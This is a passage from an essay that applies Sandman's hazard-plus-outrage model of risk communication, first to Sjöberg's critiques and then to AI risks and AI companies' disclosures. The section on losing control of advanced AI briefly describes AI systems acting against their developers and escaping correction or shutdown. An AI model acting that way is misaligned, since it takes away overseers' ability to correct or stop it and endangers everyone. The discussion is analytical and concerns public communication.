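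"Outrage" also covers too many things for these results to show which of them matters. The 1998 stories differed in whether the radiation came from nuclear waste or a natural source, whether somebody had broken the law, and whether the agency was trustworthy, which together involve at least four of Sandman's twelve components. A manager who can change only one component, such as how politely staff answer questions, doesn't know how much of the 2.8 points that change would remove. Sandman and colleagues accept that outrage is a cluster of variables and say researchers need to vary them separately.

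Lachlan and Spence (2010), in *Communicating Risks*, tested whether hazard and outrage can be measured as Sandman describes them. The data from their first laboratory study fitted the model, and in the second they successfully manipulated both hazard and outrage. They then applied their measures in a field study, which is useful because participants in the earlier experiments were imagining a situation they had read about for a few minutes. Sandman and his colleagues expected outrage to matter more in a real dispute lasting months, but they had no evidence for this.

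### Does the outrage come first?

Sandman usually treats outrage as the cause of people's exaggerated view of a hazard. Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, suspects that much of the causation runs the other way. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), he argues that dread is probably a consequence of thinking a risk is large. If you expect a reactor accident to kill thousands of people, you will dread it for that reason. Psychometric studies can't show which causes which, because they collect all the ratings at once and look for correlations.

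In Study One, people who distrusted the spokesman also tended to think the risk was serious, with a correlation of about .6. But when the researchers made him less trustworthy, the seriousness ratings hardly changed. A correlation between distrust and perceived risk can therefore mislead readers about whether one causes the other.

The experiments also contain evidence for Sjöberg's direction, in which perceived hazard affects outrage. In Study Three, people who read about the worse spill thought the agency had handled it less appropriately, although the official behaved just as well as in the story of the small spill. In the 1998 experiment, average anger among high-outrage readers was 3.46 on a five-point scale when they had only the risk figure, 2.91 with the chart, and 2.75 with the comparison to normal radiation. Outrage makes people feel more threatened, but learning that a hazard is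 small can also make them less angry. In his handout, Sandman advises reducing the outrage before trying to correct people's view of the hazard, but these results suggest that a trusted source could start with the data.

### Sjöberg's case against the psychometric research

Sjöberg also thinks the research Sandman drew on explains much less than the researchers claimed. They usually averaged everyone's ratings of each hazard before looking for patterns. Suppose one person fears pesticides and another doesn't, for reasons unrelated to dread or novelty. Averaging cancels out such differences, so dread and novelty seem to explain more than they do. Sjöberg says they explain 60 percent or more of the variation in averaged ratings. *Factors in Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 2000) reports that they explain only about 20 percent of the variation in individuals' ratings.

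*Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) accepts that averaging inflates the results, but points out that most studies without averaging asked why some people see more risk than others, whereas the original studies asked why some hazards seem riskier than others. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) finds that the psychometric factors explain more about individuals than critics had supposed. This reply helps Sandman's case because his main question is why the public fears nuclear waste more than radon. It is less helpful to a manager who has to deal with individuals in a public meeting.

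Sjöberg's own model seems to explain well over 30 to 40 percent of the variation. The version for nuclear waste, described in Sjöberg (1996), *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, predicts perceived risk from people's attitude to nuclear power, their fear of natural background radiation and how risky they find other things. He says that statistical modelling supports treating the attitude as a cause of perceived risk. But people may dislike nuclear power because they think it is risky, so the question about causation that he raises about dread also applies to his own model.

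Sjöberg (2003), in *Risk perception, emotion and policy*, reports that fear and anxiety had only a weak influence on attitudes to a Swedish nuclear waste repository. The expected severity of the consequences mattered most. This fits Sandman's model less well, because severity is half of his definition of hazard, so these people were responding to hazard, even if they gave little weight to its probability. But Sjöberg also finds that people object to technologies that seem to tamper with nature, which is close to Sandman's point that industrial risks cause more outrage than natural ones.

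Sjöberg's work also casts doubt on the experts' estimates of hazard. Nuclear specialists rated the risks of nuclear power much lower than the public did, but agreed with the public about radon. Food specialists likewise rated some of the risks they were responsible for lower than the public did, but agreed with the public about risks they weren't responsible for. The specialists may know more about their own field, but a manager who relies on them to decide that a hazard is small should get a second opinion from someone who isn't responsible for it.

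Trust in the people managing a risk typically explains about 10 percent of the variation in perceived risk, according to Sjöberg, who thinks doubts about science itself matter more. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg (2006) warns that respecting people's feelings won't be enough to win their trust. He had been struck by interviews in two small Swedish communities that had voted against further studies for a nuclear waste repository. Some residents didn't really distrust the industry, the experts or the authorities but still didn't want the waste.

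## Applying the model to risks from AI

Sandman seems not to have applied his formula to AI. His website lists his new work through May 2026, and none of the titles mentions AI. Most of his work since 2020 concerns COVID-19 and distrust of public health agencies, and by 2023 he was describing himself as back in "near-retirement".

Warwick, a communication consultant in Melbourne, applies the model to AI in general terms in *Public Perception of AI is a Signal*, arguing that AI provokes both dread and fear of the unknown. Warwick adds that people resent risks they didn't choose, which helps explain why some refuse to use AI tools at all. Employers introducing AI should therefore consider how staff and the public feel about it, as well as data leaks and errors. Warwick treats the formula as an account of "perceived risk", the reading Sandman wrote it to oppose, and reports no ratings of AI.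 It is also doubtful that novelty adds to the fear, because in Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 data, dread raised judgments of risk but the unknown factor lowered them. In *AI Magazine*, Mannes argues more broadly for using risk communication alongside regulation to build trust in AI.

The table applies Sandman's checklist to two very different AI risks. Warwick doesn't apply it to any particular AI risk. The entries are inferences from Sandman's definitions, and he might score the risks differently.

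| Component | Data centre near homes | Loss of control over advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Residents can object, but may lose | Most people have no say |
| Control | The operator | A few companies now, perhaps nobody later |
| Fairness | Neighbours get the noise, customers elsewhere get the service | Everyone bears the risk, but the profits go to a few |
| Memorability | Residents can visit a similar site | Plenty of films, but no actual case |
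| Catastrophe | Unlikely | As large as a harm can be |
| Knowability | Anyone can measure noise | Experts disagree, with no past cases to go on |
| Trust | Depends on how the developer behaves | More people distrust AI developers than trust them |

### A data centre next door

AI companies need very large data centres to train and run their systems. If a developer wants to build one across the road from a housing estate, the neighbours will probably ask about noise from the cooling fans, exhaust from the backup generators, water use and electricity bills. These are all questions about hazard. A developer who mistakes the question about bills for outrage will offer sympathy to people who want a figure. That figure should come from someone with no stake in the project, because Sjöberg found that specialists often rated risks they were responsible for lower than the public did.

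If the independent estimates are low and the neighbours are still furious, Sandman's closest precedent is the power plant whose neighbours faced modest risks for almost no benefit. A data centre usually employs few people once it is running, and its customers can live anywhere, so even calm neighbours might reasonably refuse it. Sandman would tell the developer to concede this and improve the offer. The developer could negotiate compensation, sign a contract to cover any rise in local bills, and put up noise meters that people can read from the street, like the neon sign on the Japanese incinerator. If the developer asked the council to keep its plans confidential, it should admit this and apologise before somebody else finds out.

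Some of the anger may have little to do with the building. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of the respondents, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. People on lower incomes worried more about AI's harms. The researchers suggest that these people see AI as part of a system that already works against them.

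Quieter fans at a data centre don't address the concerns of a neighbour who expects to lose a job to AI. The planning meeting may be the only place where that person can object to AI in front of an official who has to listen. The developer can't resolve that complaint, and would do better to say so than to respond with another noise survey.

### Losing control of advanced AI

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people who built them and nobody can correct them or switch them off. In the worst case, everyone dies. Judging by the checklist, this risk should make people very angry, because a few companies are choosing it for everybody else, the science is uncertain, and the possible harm is enormous. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in the 2025 survey, 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent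 thought they did.

Yet few people treat the danger as urgent. When pollsters ask, around 60 percent say they are concerned about losing control of AI, a share that held steady from 2023 to 2025. When people named important problems without prompting, they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Several studies also find that the public, like most experts, considers an AI catastrophe unlikely.

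Sandman distinguishes between how outrage-prone a situation is and how outraged people are. Loss of control over AI scores high on the first and low on the second. A likely reason is that nobody can point to a case of it. People can picture a robot uprising from *The Terminator*, but Trippenbach and colleagues think such films make the danger look like fiction. Sandman's checklist helps to explain this result afterwards, but it doesn't weight its components, so nobody could have used it to predict that one missing component would matter more than all the others.

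### Rouse the public or calm it?

To choose a task, a communicator also needs to know the size of the hazard. Sandman leaves that to the experts, who disagree about AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that if AI systems soon take over improving AI, everyone will probably die. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low in its August 2026 risk report, up from very low in February. Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Both could be right, because Anthropic was rating existing models and Mowshowitz was predicting what comes next.

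Sandman's definition of hazard makes small differences of opinion about probability very important. With about 8 billion people alive, the multiplication goes like this:

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 |

So the hazard can be very large even if the catastrophe is unlikely. Anyone who calls it small has to argue either that the probability is near the bottom of the table or that multiplying a guess by 8 billion is uninformative. The second argument is reasonable, because there are no past cases to estimate these probabilities from, but it leaves the hazard unknown, and none of Sandman's tasks covers an unknown hazard.

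The disagreement also means that two communicators can both use the model correctly and still differ on whether the public is exaggerating the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 will see apathy in the polls, since hardly anyone ranks the problem first. Sandman advises that person to use precaution advocacy. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will see 60 percent of the public worrying needlessly, and will turn to outrage management.

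Better data can settle such a dispute when people accept the scale. In the 1998 radiation experiment, a chart reassured angry readers by showing where their own radiation level stood among known risks. Nobody can draw that chart for loss of control over AI. Sandman's exception for very large hazards doesn't help either, because a hazard like the sniper frightens only people who believe it exists.

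Both sides could still follow Sandman's advice to include their critics' estimates in the range. An AI company would have to mention its most worried critics' estimates, and a campaigner would have to mention that many experts think extinction is unlikely. If he is right that people forgive a false alarm more easily than a failure to warn, the campaigner has less reason to comply.

### Extinction, jobs and children

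Trippenbach and colleagues want to rouse the public and argue that warnings about extinction have not done so. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a widely reported statement on the danger in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had been talking to a chatbot.

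The researchers offer three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first reason fits badly with Sandman's checklist, in which dread makes people take a risk more seriously, because it implies that too much dread makes them stop listening. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to AI risk.

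In October 2025, the researchers had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about extinction scored lowest. In their abstract, the researchers describe extinction as the weakest theme across all demographics, but in their results it ranked fourth of the six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

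The method only ranks messages against each other. Everyone in the test heard a message, so it can't show how much, if at all, a warning about extinction raises concern. Calling a message compelling also takes less effort than signing a petition. Three messages per theme is a small sample, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected their own risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

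Sandman would probably have expected the ranking. Raine's death is memorable, harm to children is on Sandman's longer list of components, and a worker whose employer brings in AI has somebody to blame. Extinction might rank higher if people could picture it. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion, which Trippenbach and colleagues attributed to viewers' knowledge of Hiroshima and memories of bombed cities.

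For their plan to reduce the risk of catastrophe, anger about jobs and chatbots would have to lead to measures that could also make a catastrophe less likely, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They accept that it might lead only to age limits. The plan also raises a question of honesty, since a campaigner who talks about jobs because messages about extinction test badly is hiding a motive. Under Sandman's rule on secrets, that is safe only if nobody will find out or nobody will mind, and people could find out because the strategy is already in a published paper.

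Events in 2026 complicate the claim that warnings about the most extreme risks have no effect. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. According to a November article in the magazine *Reason*, Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The Act has not become law. Two politicians can introduce a bill without a public movement behind them, so the Act is better evidence about Congress than about voters. The survey and the message test predate the Act, so researchers would have to repeat them to find out whether extinction still comes last.

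### What the companies admit and what they withhold

The public depends on AI companies for much of the evidence about the hazard. Sandman ranks "radical honesty" above every other strategy for managing outrage. Two disclosures from late 2026 show how far a company can follow this advice when some of the facts are valuable or dangerous.

One example concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to notice problems. In its public August report, the company described the work as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It gave a private version to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added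 that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

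By Sandman's rules, the public wording was a mistake, even though it matched the central estimate. Like the factory's "Emissions down 27 percent!", it was accurate but likely to look evasive once people learned the rest. Sandman advises erring on the high side, so Anthropic could have written "about two, and possibly more", which is close to what METR suggested.

Anthropic did better elsewhere in the report. According to The Next Web, it disclosed that it had let contractors' chats run for eleven months without the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. Sandman would have put the news about the filters at the top, but it was in the fourth section of a very long document, and most of the coverage led with the misalignment rating.

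Anthropic also let METR examine internal data and interview staff from August to October. METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also argued that the details were commercially sensitive and acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

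Those two reasons deserve different amounts of sympathy, because helping other labs go faster could increase the hazard for everyone, while losing a commercial lead mainly hurts Anthropic. Readers can't tell which reason explains each cut, but they know roughly what is missing because METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic could share control, as Sandman recommends, by letting someone without a stake in the company decide what to remove. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report.

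The other disclosure came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say that the weaknesses have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. Newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

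They don't fully explain why, but they say that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The implied reason is that publishing the methods would help attackers before everyone has switched to the new standards.

If Anthropic and OpenAI withheld details to avoid helping people break encryption, they had a good reason, since publishing a method may greatly increase the hazard. Sandman's examples don't cover this problem, because a company that tells its neighbours about contaminated groundwater doesn't contaminate it any further. Anthropic and OpenAI could still be candid about everything else, and they largely were. They admitted that they were holding things back and told people what to do. They could also have stated their reason in a sentence, said when they expected to publish the rest,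 and named independent cryptographers who had checked their reassurance.

That reassurance is hard to assess. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the companies name no affected algorithm. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in a notice issued the same day with two other federal bodies, it found no immediate and widespread threat. The companies are also bringing forward their own move to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

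These statements may all be true, since a flaw that takes time to exploit can still justify hurrying. But people who read that there is no immediate threat, and then see both companies rushing to replace their own locks, will wonder what "immediate" means. Sandman would advise the companies to raise that question themselves. They could say that the discovery is worrying, that this is why they are hurrying, and that for now the public has to take their word for the rest.
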